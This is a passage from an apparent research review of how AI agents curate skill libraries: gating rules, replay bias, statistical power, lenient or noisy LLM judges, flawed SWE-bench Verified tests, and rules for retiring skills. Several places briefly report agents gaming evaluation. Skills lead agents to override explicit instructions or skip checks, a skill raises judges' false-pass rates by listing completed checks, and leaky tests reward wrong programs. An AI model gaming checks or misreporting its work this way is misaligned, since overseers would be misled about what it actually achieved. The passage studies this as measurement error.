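If skills do harm mainly where the model already succeeds without them, an agent could leave them out there. Zhang and Long built a gate that does this by loading a skill only if the model's average score without it is below 0.8. This is a rough version of retiring a skill based on the model's unaided score. They also tried two gates that used statistical models to predict each skill's effect from 17 features, including the unaided score and the size of the skill's files. As an extreme case, they tested a rule that chose whichever condition had scored higher.

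They evaluated each rule in three ways. Replay gives the rule the recorded score with the skill if it loads the skill, and the recorded score without it otherwise. The shuffled-label test repeats the replay after shuffling the with-skill and without-skill labels, so that no rule can gain from a real skill effect. The held-out test uses some trials to make the decision and others to score it. The table gives each rule's gain, in percentage points, over always loading the skills.

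| Rule | Replay | Shuffled labels | Held-out trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load if unaided score is below 0.8 | +2.92 | +4.5 | +0.12 |
| Load if predicted gain is above 0.02 | +2.95 | +6.5 | −0.01 |
| Load if predicted gain is positive and risk of loss is low | +2.12 | +5.7 | −0.33 |
| Choose the higher recorded score | +5.24 | +9.7 | −1.61 |

In replay, the simple cutoff seems to add almost three points. It adds even more when the labels are random, but almost nothing on held-out trials, where the 95% interval for the gain is −0.67 to +0.93.

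The error arises because replay uses the same trials to make the decision and to score it. Zhang and Long give the example of a skill with no effect, on a task that the model passes 70% of the time either way. The probability that all three trials without the skill pass is 0.7³, or about 0.34. When they do, the unaided score is 1.0, so the gate leaves the skill out and replay scores the gate at 1.0. Always loading the skill would score 0.7 on average. The gate therefore appears to gain 0.3 in 34% of cases, or about ten points on average, even though a fresh trial would pass 70% of the time whatever the gate decided.

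The apparent gain is probably larger with shuffled labels because leaving out a skill then does no harm, whereas in the real data the gate sometimes leaves out a skill that helps. The held-out test puts the gate at a slight disadvantage, since setting aside a trial leaves it with less evidence than it would have in use. Even so, choosing the condition with the higher recorded score did worse than always loading the skills, and the 95% interval for that difference excludes zero. This rule leaves out the skill when the two conditions tie, although some of those skills help on later trials.

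One of the prediction models was close to chance at recognising harmful skills on tasks it had not seen, among cells where a loss was possible. Given one cell with a loss and one without, it ranked the loss as riskier 52% of the time. Without those two restrictions, the figure was about 88%, but checking only whether the model attempting the task had ever passed it without the skill gives 83%, because a loss is impossible if it hadn't.

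Zhang and Long rule out relying on the difference between two sets of three runs to retire a skill. They leave open whether a gate could work if it measured the unaided score on separate trials.

### How much real harm the tests could miss

The held-out loss of 9.9 points is the main evidence against treating every loss as luck. Its 95% interval, −16.8 to −2.7, excludes zero. If skills had no harmful effects anywhere, cells chosen for bad luck should have returned to zero or above. Zhang and Long accept that these cells aren't pure noise on average, but they warn against reading 9.9 out of 56.2 as the share of harm that is real. A temporary server fault could also have affected several trials in the same condition, including the held-out one.

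The absence of significant losses is weak evidence that there were no real losses, because the tests have little power. Zhang and Long estimate that, with three trials per condition in each of 18 configurations, a true loss on a task must exceed about 24 points to be detected 80% of the time. Ten trials per condition would lower this threshold to about 13 points. By the same approximation, three trials would detect a true ten-point loss only about 27% of the time, and correcting for testing many tasks would reduce that further.

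An agent that curates its own library is in a worse position, since it has only one configuration to learn from. It would need about 310 trials with a skill and 310 without it to detect a ten-point loss 80% of the time.

In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for harm by reading what the agent did. They collected 125 cases in which an agent failed a task with one skill but passed it in a comparison run, which used no skill in 38 cases and a different skill on the same subject in 87. In 86 of the 125 cases, they concluded that a seemingly relevant skill had led the agent to get a required part of the solution wrong or omit it. In another 24, the agent put its output in the wrong place.

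But each of these comparisons is between two single runs. If a skill has no effect and the agent passes 70% of the time, 21% of such pairs will still show a failure with the skill and a success without it. Chance affects comparisons between skills even more, because the researchers had up to six skills for each task. If none of the six has any effect, when a run with one skill fails, a run with at least one of the others will almost always succeed.

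Dong and colleagues did discard well over half of their initial candidates, and a log can show more than a score can. If the task requires a file in one folder and the agent puts it in a different folder named by the skill, the skill is a likely cause. But one run's log can't show how often that mistake would recur. Choosing runs for their bad outcomes also exaggerates whatever went wrong in them. In the later batch of SkillsBench runs, agents with skills ran out of time 1.26 times as often as agents without them. Among the cells that Zhang and Long selected for an apparent loss, the ratio was 2.3.

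Two other evaluations suggest that some losses are due to chance and others to harmful skills. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) reports lower overall scores with skills in 87 of 947 paired cases. Some of these came from unstable runs, including one that produced no scored trials. In others, the agent read the skill and then skipped a check or gave an incomplete answer. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) reports losses of up to 17.0 points from skills whose templates led agents to override the task's explicit instructions. Chance probably accounts for most of the size of the losses in SkillsBench, but a curator that assumed every loss was chance would keep some harmful skills.

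### Demanding more evidence before a change

If luck causes most bad decisions, a curator should do better by waiting for stronger evidence. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) tested this with small language models that edited their own instructions over many rounds. The usual rule keeps an edit if it raises the score on a reused set of 40 problems. When no real improvement was available, this rule accepted between 13 and 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them showed no benefit on 120 fresh problems. The smallest model ended 4.9 points below where it had started.

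PACE replaces the rule with a betting game. It runs the old and new instructions on the same problems and ignores any problem on which both pass or both fail. The stake starts at 1, grows by 50% whenever only the new version passes, and shrinks by 50% whenever only the old one does. The system accepts the edit once the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the new version is no better, the game is at best fair, so the probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. With this test, the models accepted fewer than one edit per run when there was nothing to gain. However, a small improvement may never win often enough to be accepted. In an experiment where a real improvement of about 18 points was available, the models with PACE gained 14.

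Hu and Tang found less benefit from such caution. They fixed their hypotheses in advance, and none of the stricter rules they tried beat the usual one over whole runs. On a question-classification task, a conventional significance test finished 7.4 points behind the usual rule with the smaller model and 12.3 points behind with the larger one. They also did not see the loss of accuracy that ZayxShawn reported when there was nothing to gain.

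Many of the rewrites in Hu and Tang's study were also truly harmful. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of them improved on the instructions they would have replaced, depending on the model and task. Raising the number of test items from 16 to 256 added 10.5 and 6.4 points to the two models' final gains on the sorting task, but made no detectable difference on maths problems. These results favour collecting more trials over applying a stricter threshold to the same few.

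Running more trials of one finished library doesn't capture the chance variation in how the library was built. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, ran two memory systems three times each under identical conditions. Early luck affects what an agent writes down, which affects its later tasks, so each run ends with a different memory store. In 17 of 24 comparisons, results varied more between runs with memory than between runs without it. The better system's advantage of 1.5 points on one benchmark was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). A developer who ran that system only once could easily have seen a clear success or a clear failure.

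### When a fifth of the labels are wrong

In *Hypothesis-Driven Skill Optimization for LLM Agents*, Shang and Yang (2026) deliberately added chance error to a curation loop. One copy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, acts as the agent in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Another copy reads the agent's logs and proposes skills, each with a prediction of what it will improve. The system tests a proposed skill by running the same tasks with and without it.

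A skill must raise the success rate by at least 0.05 at each of three stages, which test it on four, eight and 32 tasks of the kind it is meant for. The system also runs two, four and 12 guardrail tasks, which are outside the skill's intended scope. It rejects a skill that causes any loss on the first guardrail set or more than one on either of the later sets. The model that proposed the skills reviews the evidence before a skill enters the library.

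The researchers flipped 20% of the success and failure labels at random while the system was finding and testing skills, then scored the final agent with correct labels. The agent completed 47.6% of its tasks, compared with 47.4% when no labels were flipped and 40.5% with no skills.

Random flips do only mild harm to a rule that compares two conditions. If 20% of outcomes are flipped and the true success rate is p, the recorded rate is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.6p. Subtracting two such rates cancels the 0.2, so a skill's measured gain shrinks to 60% of its true size but keeps the right sign on average. The flips do more harm to a rule with a fixed pass-rate threshold, because they pull every recorded rate towards one half.

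Label flips make it harder for good skills to be admitted. Suppose each run's label flips independently, and a new skill makes no difference to the guardrail tasks. On any one of these tasks, the labels will show a false loss 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the time. The skill would then pass all three sets of guardrail tasks only about 25% of the time. This may be why the system admitted so few skills. Shang and Yang describe a single narrow skill from the noisy run, about reaching the sink in cleaning tasks, and the agent opened a skill in only 28 of 420 final attempts.

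The rise from 40.5% to 47.6% is about 30 extra successes in 420 attempts, but the agent opened a skill in only 28 attempts. Even if all 28 would otherwise have failed, the skill's full text couldn't account for the whole gain. The agent also saw short summaries of relevant skills, which may have helped, but some of the gain may be luck. If the attempts are independent, the gain has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Clean and noisy feedback differed by about one success, but with this much chance variation, the experiment could easily have missed a loss of several points.

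Shang and Yang present the result as evidence that this pairing of models is robust at this level of noise, not that noise helps, and all their tests use ALFWorld. The experiment covers only the admission of skills, so it gives no evidence about how many good skills a curator would delete on equally noisy feedback. The flips hit successes and failures at the same rate whichever skill was in use, so no skill could score higher because it made failures look like successes.

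## The case that a lenient judge is worse than a noisy one

Shang and Yang flipped successes and failures equally often, but a real judge may err far more often in one direction than the other. *The Blind Curator*, published in July 2026 by the team behind *Ratchet*, argues that a judge that passes failed attempts does a different kind of damage from a noisy one. Past a certain level of leniency, it argues, no amount of data will make retirement work again.

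### How false passes move the cut-off

Let α be the false-pass rate, the share of failed attempts that the judge passes, and β the false-fail rate, the share of successful attempts that it fails. A skill with true pass rate p succeeds in a share p of its attempts, and the judge passes 1 − β of those. It fails in the remaining 1 − p, and the judge passes α of those. The reported rate is therefore:

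q = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p) = α + (1 − α − β)p

As long as α + β is less than 1, q rises with p, so better skills still get higher reported rates. A curator that removes a skill when q is at or below a cut-off θ is really removing it when:

p ≤ (θ − α) / (1 − α − β)

The table applies this to the *Ratchet* rule, where θ is 0.45.

| False-pass rate α | False-fail rate β | True pass rate at which removal starts |
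|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.42 |

With a false-pass rate of 0.20, the curator keeps every skill whose true pass rate is above 0.31. At 0.40, it removes only skills that almost never work. At 0.45, a skill that always fails has a reported pass rate of 0.45, and at any higher false-pass rate the curator keeps even that skill, barring an unlucky sample. The false-fail rate doesn't affect this cutoff, because it applies only to successes and a skill that always fails has none.

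Many bad skills avoid retirement well before then. One with a true pass rate of 0.30 is kept once α exceeds about 0.21, and one with a true pass rate of 0.40 is kept once α exceeds about 0.08. If a library's worst skills are only slightly below the cut-off, a judge that passes one failure in ten stops retirement.

A strict judge moves the cut-off the other way. With a false-fail rate β of 0.30 and no false passes, a skill that succeeds 60% of the time has a reported success rate of 0.42, and the curator deletes it. If β were 0.55, the curator would delete even a skill that never fails.

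Extra trials make the lenient case worse. In the earlier example, a lenient judge raised a skill's pass rate from a true 0.25 to a reported 0.475, so the curator will remove the skill only if sampling error brings the recorded rate down to 0.45 or below. More trials reduce that error. If the curator checks the skill once, the chance of removal is about 34% after 100 trials and about 6% after 1,000.

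Errors that are equally common in both directions do much less harm here. If α and β both equal e, the *Ratchet* score becomes:

2q − 1 = (1 − 2e)(2p − 1)

Error rates of 20% in each direction shrink the score towards zero but don't change its sign. Because the threshold of −0.10 is already close to zero, the true cut-off moves only from 0.45 to 0.42.

That protection depends on the threshold, however, and other systems use different ones. *SkillMentor* has an eviction threshold of 5%. If its success rates came from a judge that passed 5% of failures, a skill that never worked would have an expected success rate of 5% and stay in the library. This would happen whether or not the judge also failed 5% of successes. Symmetric noise can therefore disable a curator with a very low threshold, even though it is harmless to one with a threshold near one half.

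### What happened when researchers added false passes

To test whether a real curation loop behaves like this, the team needed attempts whose correct scores it already knew. It scored them with a deterministic reward, which always gives the same output the same score, and corrupted the scores before the curator saw them. The team could then attribute any change in the curator's behaviour to the corruption. The main tests used report writing with no reference answers, and the team repeated them on code generation as a check.

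Retirement still worked under symmetric noise, but false passes stopped it beyond a sharp threshold, in both domains and at different underlying failure rates. Only graders with almost no false passes, comparable to a program that verifies the answer, were safe. The algebra suggests that the safe range is so narrow because slightly bad skills avoid retirement even at false-pass rates far below 0.45.

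The researchers also had to separate skills retired for a low score from those evicted to keep the library under its cap. Zhang and colleagues report that in the main *Ratchet* runs, the agent wrote about 152 skills, the curator retired 89, and 50 were active at the end. That total of 89 doesn't show how many skills were removed because of the cap. A lenient judge could keep the score rule from retiring any skills while evictions under the cap kept the removal count at a normal level.

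The cap gives some protection because, if the judge is equally lenient towards every skill, the lowest scorer is still the worst skill in the long run. But at a false-pass rate of 0.40, the gap between two skills' scores shrinks to 60% of its true size, so the curator needs more than twice as many trials to rank them with the same confidence.

The cap also works only while new skills keep arriving, and false passes can stop that too. *Ratchet* writes a skill only after three similar failures within the last six rounds. Suppose four attempts fail in the same way. If the judge passes 40% of failures at random, it still marks at least three of the four as failures about 48% of the time. If it passes 80%, that falls to about 3%. Without new skills there are no evictions, so bad skills stay in the library.

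*The Blind Curator* found lower quality on evaluation tasks only where the same false passes also deprived the agent of new skills. Elsewhere, quality held steady even though retirement had stopped. The paper fairly describes its contribution as a result about safety, not performance. Disabling a curator has little effect if few skills are harmful, as the SkillsBench reanalysis suggests, or if the router seldom picks the harmful ones. But it removes protection that would matter if a seriously harmful skill arrived.

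This weakens the claim that leniency is worse than noise. Leniency does more damage to the retirement rule and is harder to notice, but a curator that acts on too few trials can do more damage to the agent, as it did in the version of *Ratchet* that retired nearly its whole library. A strict judge may do even more damage if deletion is permanent, since it removes skills that were helping. Its effects are easier to see, though, because recorded pass rates fall and the library shrinks.

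*Ratchet*'s guarantee has the weakness that the later work exposes. With the default settings, the proof allows the agent's expected pass rate to fall up to 0.35 below its rate without skills. This margin is the sum of the retirement threshold (0.10), an allowance for sampling error (0.20) and an allowance for the chance that some skill's estimate has a larger error (0.05). The pass rate without skills on the main benchmark was about 0.26, so the lower bound there was negative and any pass rate would satisfy it.

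The proof also assumes that the curator's score is an unbiased estimate of a skill's contribution. The allowance for sampling error shrinks as trials accumulate, but the margin has no term for a biased judge. With a false-pass rate of 0.30, a skill whose recorded score is just above −0.10 can have a true score of −0.57. The experiments couldn't reveal this problem because unit tests graded the programs, and the benchmark adds extra tests to catch wrong programs that would otherwise pass. Zhang and colleagues list a related limitation, which is that mistakes by the model that labels failures can become lasting skills.

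### How lenient judges are in practice

Injecting errors shows how a given false-pass rate affects a curator, but not what rate to expect. *SkillTV-Bench* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how well judges recognise when agents that use skills succeed. It used recorded runs from SkillsBench, where a program had already checked each result, and hid that verdict from the judge. The judge saw the task and the agent's steps, available skills and output files.

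The test set has 203 runs from 14 tasks. The published precision and recall figures correspond to 47 successes, 156 failures, and the error rates below.

| Judge | False-pass rate | False-fail rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 68% | 15% |
| Majority vote of the three | 70% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a rubric for each task | 60% | 34% |
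| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an agent that can inspect files | 67% | 19% |
| The same agent with refined judging instructions | 46% | 28% |

All seven false-pass rates are above 0.45. At these rates, a curator using the *Ratchet* threshold and any of these judges would in the long run keep a skill that failed every time. The last judge's rate is so close to 0.45 that the sample is not enough to tell whether its true rate is above or below it. GPT-5.2 passed failures slightly more often than successes, though the difference could be chance, so its verdicts carried almost no information.

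These rates probably overstate the leniency a typical curator would face. Han and colleagues kept only tasks on which some runs passed and others failed, so the set leaves out tasks that every agent fails, where failure may be more obvious. The correct answers also came from SkillsBench's own graders. Some of those graders enforce rules that the instructions omit, so a judge that accepts a reasonable answer would appear to make a false pass. Newer models may also do better than the ones tested.

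When the same refined judge chose among ten stored attempts at each task, the chosen attempt succeeded 45.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% when there was only one attempt. A judge can therefore be too lenient for a fixed threshold and still be useful for choosing among several attempts.

Leniency is likely to be worst on tasks the judge can't do. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) argues that, without a reference answer, a judge's ability to evaluate answers is limited by its ability to solve the problem. This is a problem for curation because skills are most valuable on tasks the model fails without them. If the model that runs *Ratchet* also graded the work, it would be checking answers to problems it had trouble solving.

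Uneven leniency can reverse the ranking of skills. Suppose the judge passes 50% of failures on hard tasks and 5% on easy ones. A skill for hard tasks with a true pass rate of 0.20 gets a reported rate of 0.60, while a skill for easy tasks with a true rate of 0.55 gets 0.57. Even the eviction rule based on the cap would remove the skill for easy tasks, although its true pass rate is higher.

Adding more judges doesn't reliably help. A majority vote among three judges that each pass 20% of failures would pass about 10% if their mistakes were independent, but the full 20% if they always made the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that votes from language-model judges were not independent, and concluded that majority voting doesn't solve the problem in general. In Han and colleagues' test, even independence wouldn't have been enough, because each of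 the three judges passed more than half of the failures, so a majority usually would too.

Other measurements are more mixed. *The RAT* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, as a judge of systems that look up documents before answering questions. The model recognised most successes but also passed a substantial share of failures, so it overestimated how well the systems worked.

A judge in *EvoSpatial* (2026), a system that curates skills for spatial reasoning, tended to be too strict rather than too lenient. It accepted only 9% of unsupported uses of a skill and agreed with human reviewers on 84% of cases. If the human verdicts define which uses are unsupported, it must have rejected at least 16% of the supported ones. At error rates of 9% and 16%, a cut-off of 0.45 would act like one of about 0.48. However, deciding whether the agent had good grounds for using a skill,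 as this judge did, may be easier than deciding whether a long task succeeded. The judge also gave the same verdict 90% of the time when asked again, so repeating the question would mostly repeat its mistakes.

Agreement between judges is weak evidence that either is right. Wang and colleagues had two models score the same 444 runs. The models' average scores differed by less than 0.01, and they agreed on 91.4% of the resulting retirement decisions. A third model then regraded 99 items near the retirement threshold. It found no support in the evidence for 9% of the full marks it could check, and found that two of 20 zero marks were wrong.

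The 9% is the share of passes that are false, while α is the share of failures that the judge passes, which can be much higher. If 80 of 100 items get full marks and 20 get zero, about seven of the 80 full marks are false and 18 of the 20 zeros are correct. The judge has therefore passed about seven of the 25 items that should have failed, a false-pass rate of nearly 30%. A single accuracy or consistency figure is thus a poor guide for a curator. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting false accepts and false rejects separately, since a reliability coefficient doesn't show which way a judge errs.

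An operator therefore needs to know α for their own judge and tasks. *The Blind Curator* proposes planting known defects in the agent's output before deployment and using the judge's response to tell which side of the threshold the judge is on.

### What comparing runs with and without the skill repairs

A gain rule avoids much of this damage. Let p₁ be the true pass rate with the skill and p₀ the rate without it. If the judge has the same error rates in both conditions, the reported gain is:

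q₁ − q₀ = (1 − α − β)(p₁ − p₀)

As with Shang and Yang's random flips, the measured gain shrinks but keeps its sign as long as α + β is below 1. With a false-pass rate of 0.60, the *Ratchet* curator could not retire any skill on its pass-rate rule. But a skill that lowers the true pass rate by 15 points would still show a six-point loss, so a curator that removes skills with negative measured gains would remove it, given enough trials.

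Judge leniency cancels only in part when a curator ranks skills by this difference, although Wang and colleagues accept that it cancels. The true gain is still multiplied by the share of failures that the judge rejects. A skill that adds 20 points on hard tasks, where the judge passes half of all failures, has a measured gain of 10 points. A skill that adds 15 points on easy tasks, where the judge passes 5% of failures, has a measured gain of about 14 points and ranks higher.

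The factor also affects rules with a cut-off other than zero. If ASSAY's judge passed 40% of failures, a skill with a true gain of 0.15 would measure 0.09, just inside the retirement band of 0.10. A lenient judge can therefore cause this rule to delete useful skills, rather than keep bad ones as a pass-rate rule would.

Small measured differences also take far more trials to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rates in *SkillTV-Bench* would shrink a true difference to 0.12 of its size, so a loss of ten points would appear as 1.2 points. Detecting that loss 80% of the time would take about 11,000 trials in each condition, compared with about 310 for a perfect judge.

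The more serious problem arises when the skill itself changes the judge's error rates. Write α₁ for the false-pass rate with the skill and α₀ for the rate without it. If there are no false fails and the skill has no effect on the true pass rate p, the reported gain is:

[α₁ + (1 − α₁)p] − [α₀ + (1 − α₀)p] = (α₁ − α₀)(1 − p)

Suppose the skill has the agent finish every report with a list of completed checks, and this raises the judge's false-pass rate from 0.10 to 0.30. If the agent succeeds half the time with or without the skill, the skill appears to add ten points to the measured success rate. On harder tasks, where the agent succeeds 10% of the time, it appears to add 18, because there are more failures for the judge to pass.

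A harmful skill can go undetected in the same way. With no false fails, the reported failure rate is (1 − α)(1 − p), which in this example is 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45 without the skill. With the skill, it stays below 0.45 as long as the true pass rate is above 0.36. The skill could therefore lower the true pass rate by nearly 14 points and still appear to help. Neither more trials nor random masks would reveal the loss.

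We lack good measurements of how often skills do this to judges, but judges do respond to presentation. Han and colleagues warn that judges may place too much trust in polished output. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, researchers padded answers with fixed, innocuous text. A measure of the resulting bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and still about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. A skill that makes an agent write longer reports could benefit from that bias even if no one intended it to.

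One defence is to make the judge check the work for itself. In their SkillsBench tests, Wang and colleagues used a judge that ran code and recalculated numerical answers before grading, so the agent's claim to have met a requirement didn't count as evidence.

### Tests that reject correct work

Replacing the model judge with a program doesn't remove both kinds of error. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem has two sets of tests. One set fails on the original code and should pass after a correct fix, and the other checks that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The agent can't see the tests, and its fix counts only if every test passes.

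OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* covers 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed tests that reject working fixes. These problems had already been through a review in 2024, when three experts checked each of 1,699 candidates to choose the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI's independent assessment, *SWE-bench Verified*, also rates the benchmark as flawed.

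The 59.4% is the share of audited problems with flawed tests, not a false-fail rate. OpenAI audited only problems that models often failed, sometimes because the tests rejected correct work, so the sample was bound to contain a higher share of bad tests than the rest of the benchmark. The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the full set, but OpenAI did not count flawed tests among the 362 problems it left out of the audit. A flawed test may also accept some correct fixes and reject others. If 16% of an agent's correct fixes did fail, a removal threshold of 0.45 would act like one of about 0.54.

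The audit bears directly on *Ratchet*, because Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified for their second experiment. They selected 150 problems that an agent without skills had failed at least once in five runs, which would tend to concentrate the flawed tests much as OpenAI's sample did. The pass rate on held-out problems rose from 0.65 to an average peak of 0.87 within 20 rounds, so most of the problems were solvable. But the critic reads every failed training attempt, including any correct fix that the tests rejected. Three such rejections with similar labels would be enough for the agent to write a skill to prevent a mistake it had not made.

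The new skill might also teach the agent what the tests expect, such as a function name that the bug report never mentions. A comparison with unaided runs would then show an improvement from the skill. If there are no false passes and the true pass rate stays at p, lowering the false-fail rate from β₀ to β₁ raises the reported pass rate by (β₀ − β₁)p. The SkillsBench earthquake task, where the skill named the map projection that the grader required, may be an example. Knowing the projection helps a user who needed it but not one who would have accepted either answer, so whether the gain is spurious depends on what the agent is for.

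Test suites also produce false passes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied models trained on programming tasks whose tests accepted some wrong programs. Sampling answers once from the model before training predicted where false passes would later concentrate, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.81 across three model families. Such errors recur on particular tasks rather than occurring at random across attempts. An agent that keeps rerunning a task with a leaky test will therefore keep recording passes for the same wrong program, and the curator will never receive the failure that should count against the skill that produced it.

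## The case that accurate scores can measure the wrong thing

With a perfect judge and unlimited trials, a curator would know exactly how often the agent succeeds with and without each skill. It could still delete skills it should keep, because the score it acts on may not measure what it needs to know. Wang and colleagues make this criticism of rules that retire a skill when its gain is close to zero. They consider a public hub, which can hold around 100,000 skills and serve many models at once. As models improve, the hub has to identify which skills a given model no longer needs and hide them from that model.

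Such a gain can mean that the model no longer needs the skill or that it fails both with and without it. To find out how common each case is, the researchers had a language model write one task for each skill, stating the goal but leaving out the knowledge the skill supplies. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, attempted each task three times with the skill and three times without it. A judge scored each attempt by the share of requirements it met, counting only those that call for knowledge from the skill.

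A high unaided score can also mean the task was too easy to need the skill. The researchers therefore kept a task only if at least one of three other models scored over 0.10 higher with the skill than without it. Only 53% of the tasks with an unaided score of 0.8 or more passed this check. After all the checks, 844 skills remained.

The table groups these skills by their two scores and shows how many skills each of four rules would retire from each group. The second rule is a version of ASSAY's rule, reduced to one task per skill.

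| Group | Skills | Gain below 0 | Gain within 0.10 of zero | Gain within 0.10 of zero and aided score at least 0.7 | Unaided score at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No longer needed (both scores at least 0.7) | 271 | 29 | 166 | 166 | 209 |
| Works (aided at least 0.7, unaided below 0.4) | 198 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails both ways (both below 0.4) | 73 | 9 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful (aided below 0.4, unaided at least 0.7) | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
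| In between | 295 | 34 | 27 | 1 | 8 |

### Why more runs do not remove the error

Wang and colleagues prove two results about gain rules. The first assigns a penalty to each kind of mistake. Let p₁ again be the true pass rate with the skill and p₀ the rate without it. Retiring a skill is correct if p₀ is at least 0.8, because the model then performs well enough without it. Retiring a skill with a lower p₀ carries a penalty of c_R, and keeping a skill when p₀ is at least 0.8 carries a penalty of c_K.

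Now take any measure of a skill's contribution that equals zero whenever p₁ = p₀, such as the difference between the two rates or the logarithm of their ratio. A rule that depends only on this measure must give the same verdict on every skill with p₁ = p₀. If it retires them all, it pays c_R for each one with p₀ below 0.8. If it keeps them all, it pays c_K for each of the others. The average cost per skill is therefore at least the smaller of these two amounts:

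average cost ≥ min(c_R × share of skills with p₁ = p₀ < 0.8, c_K × share of skills with p₁ = p₀ ≥ 0.8)

Suppose a library of 100 skills contains ten with a pass rate of 0.05 in both conditions and 20 with a pass rate of 0.95 in both. Both groups have zero gain, so a curator that looks only at the gain must either wrongly retire the ten or wrongly keep the 20. Exact ties are a simplification, but a rule that treats all gains within a band around zero alike has the same problem with near-ties. In the 844-skill library, 75 of the skills inside the band had an unaided score below 0.8.

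The second result is that the band rule becomes certain to retire any skill whose true gain is inside the band as the number of runs grows, because the measured gain approaches p₁ − p₀. Suppose the agent passes 10% of its attempts with or without the skill. With three runs in each condition, the two recorded pass rates are either equal or at least a third apart, so the rule retires the skill only when they are equal, which happens about 59% of the time. With 100 runs in each condition, it retires the skill about 97% of the time.

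A rule that requires an unaided pass rate of 0.8 would retire the same skill one time in 1,000 after three runs, and almost never after 100. Extra trials reduce chance error, but here they make the gain rule more likely to reach the wrong decision.

### What the gain rule retired

In the audit, the band rule retired 42 of the 73 skills that failed both ways, or 57.5% (95% interval 46% to 69%). In repeats of the audit with each of the three other models, the figure was between 59% and 65%. A rule that retires a skill only when its gain is strictly negative is much safer. It retired only nine of the 73, though it also retired few of the skills that the model no longer needed.

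The unaided rule's score of zero in this group is guaranteed, because the group includes only skills with unaided scores below 0.4 and the rule retires only skills with scores above 0.8. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and offer a fairer test. For 124 skills with scores on two different tasks, they used one task to decide whether to retire the skill and the other to decide which group it belonged to. The band rule then retired 45% of the skills that failed both ways, and the unaided rule retired 14%.

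This comparison covers only 29 decisions, with 13 mistakes against 4. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 7 to 52 points, so we can be fairly confident of its direction but not its size.

The library also contains more failures than an ordinary one would, because the researchers discarded skills whose tasks were too easy for Qwen3.6-27B. Adjusting for this lowered the share of the band rule's retirements that failed both ways from 17.9% to 9.9%. The audit also gives no error rate for ASSAY as its developers run it, because ASSAY averages the gain over 15 tasks, and a skill that fails both ways on one task may still help on others.

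A simple change repairs the band rule while keeping the gain. If the rule retires a skill only when the skill's aided score is at least 0.7, it removes none of the 73, and on the two-task test it removes 7%. Its verdicts were at least as consistent across tasks as the unaided rule's. The audit is therefore strong evidence against using the gain alone, but it doesn't show that a curator must stop comparing runs with and without the skill.

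### A benchmark that detected no harm

The researchers then retired skills in SkillsBench. They wrote a test task for each of its 200 skills, dropped the tasks that gave away part of the answer or failed their other checks, and had 59 skills left to judge. The unaided rule retired 18 of these and the band rule retired 31, including ten that both rules retired.

Here the band rule used pass/fail results, as ASSAY does, and a run passed only if it met every requirement. On 28 of the 59 tasks, no run in either condition passed, so both pass rates and the gain were zero, and the rule retired the skill. These cases make up 28 of the rule's 31 retirements.

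Most of them can't have been skills that fail both ways. On the requirements that depend on the skill, the model scored 0.555 on average without help, and the skills raised that score. All-or-nothing marking had hidden the improvement. An agent that meets each of ten requirements 80% of the time, independently, will meet all ten in about 11% of its runs and has about an even chance of never doing so in six attempts.

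Yet neither rule's deletions did detectable damage. Across 81 benchmark tasks, the band rule's deletions lowered the average score by 0.6 points (95% interval from a gain of 1.7 to a loss of 3.1), and the unaided rule's deletions raised it by 0.2 (from a loss of 2.4 to a gain of 2.7). Deleting every skill lowered the average by 19.1 points, so the benchmark can detect the loss of skills that an agent needs. Wang and colleagues accept that the benchmark shows no difference between the rules.

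This result deserves as much weight as the audit, because a curator cares about what the agent can do afterwards. It is partly expected, since removing a skill can't lower the score on a task the agent fails with or without it. But many of the deleted skills helped on their test tasks, so removing them should have lowered the score. SkillsBench supplies more than two skills per task on average, and the remaining skills may have compensated. The test could also have missed a loss. The band rule's deletions affected only 25 of the 81 tasks, so an average loss of 3.1 points across all tasks, the top of the interval, would mean an average loss of about ten points on those 25.

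Removing skills because the model already scores well without them appears to do little harm, but there is not much sign that it improves results. In Zhang and Long's held-out test, leaving out such skills produced almost no gain.

### What retirement is supposed to mean

The first proof depends on how it defines a mistake. Wang and colleagues treat retirement as certifying that the model can do the job alone. Under that definition, a rule based on the true unaided rate must be perfect, and a rule based on the gain must fail on ties.

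Suppose instead that retirement means "not useful here", so that a curator should remove a skill whenever it adds nothing for this agent on these tasks. The unaided rule then keeps skills it should remove. Take two skills for tasks that the model passes 20% of the time on its own. One raises the rate to 80% and the other leaves it at 20%. The unaided rule keeps both because their unaided scores are identical. Useless skills would build up in the library and compete with useful ones for selection by the router. The rule also removes some skills that help, since 39 of the 209 it retired from the group that the model supposedly no longer needed still raised the score by 0.10 or more.

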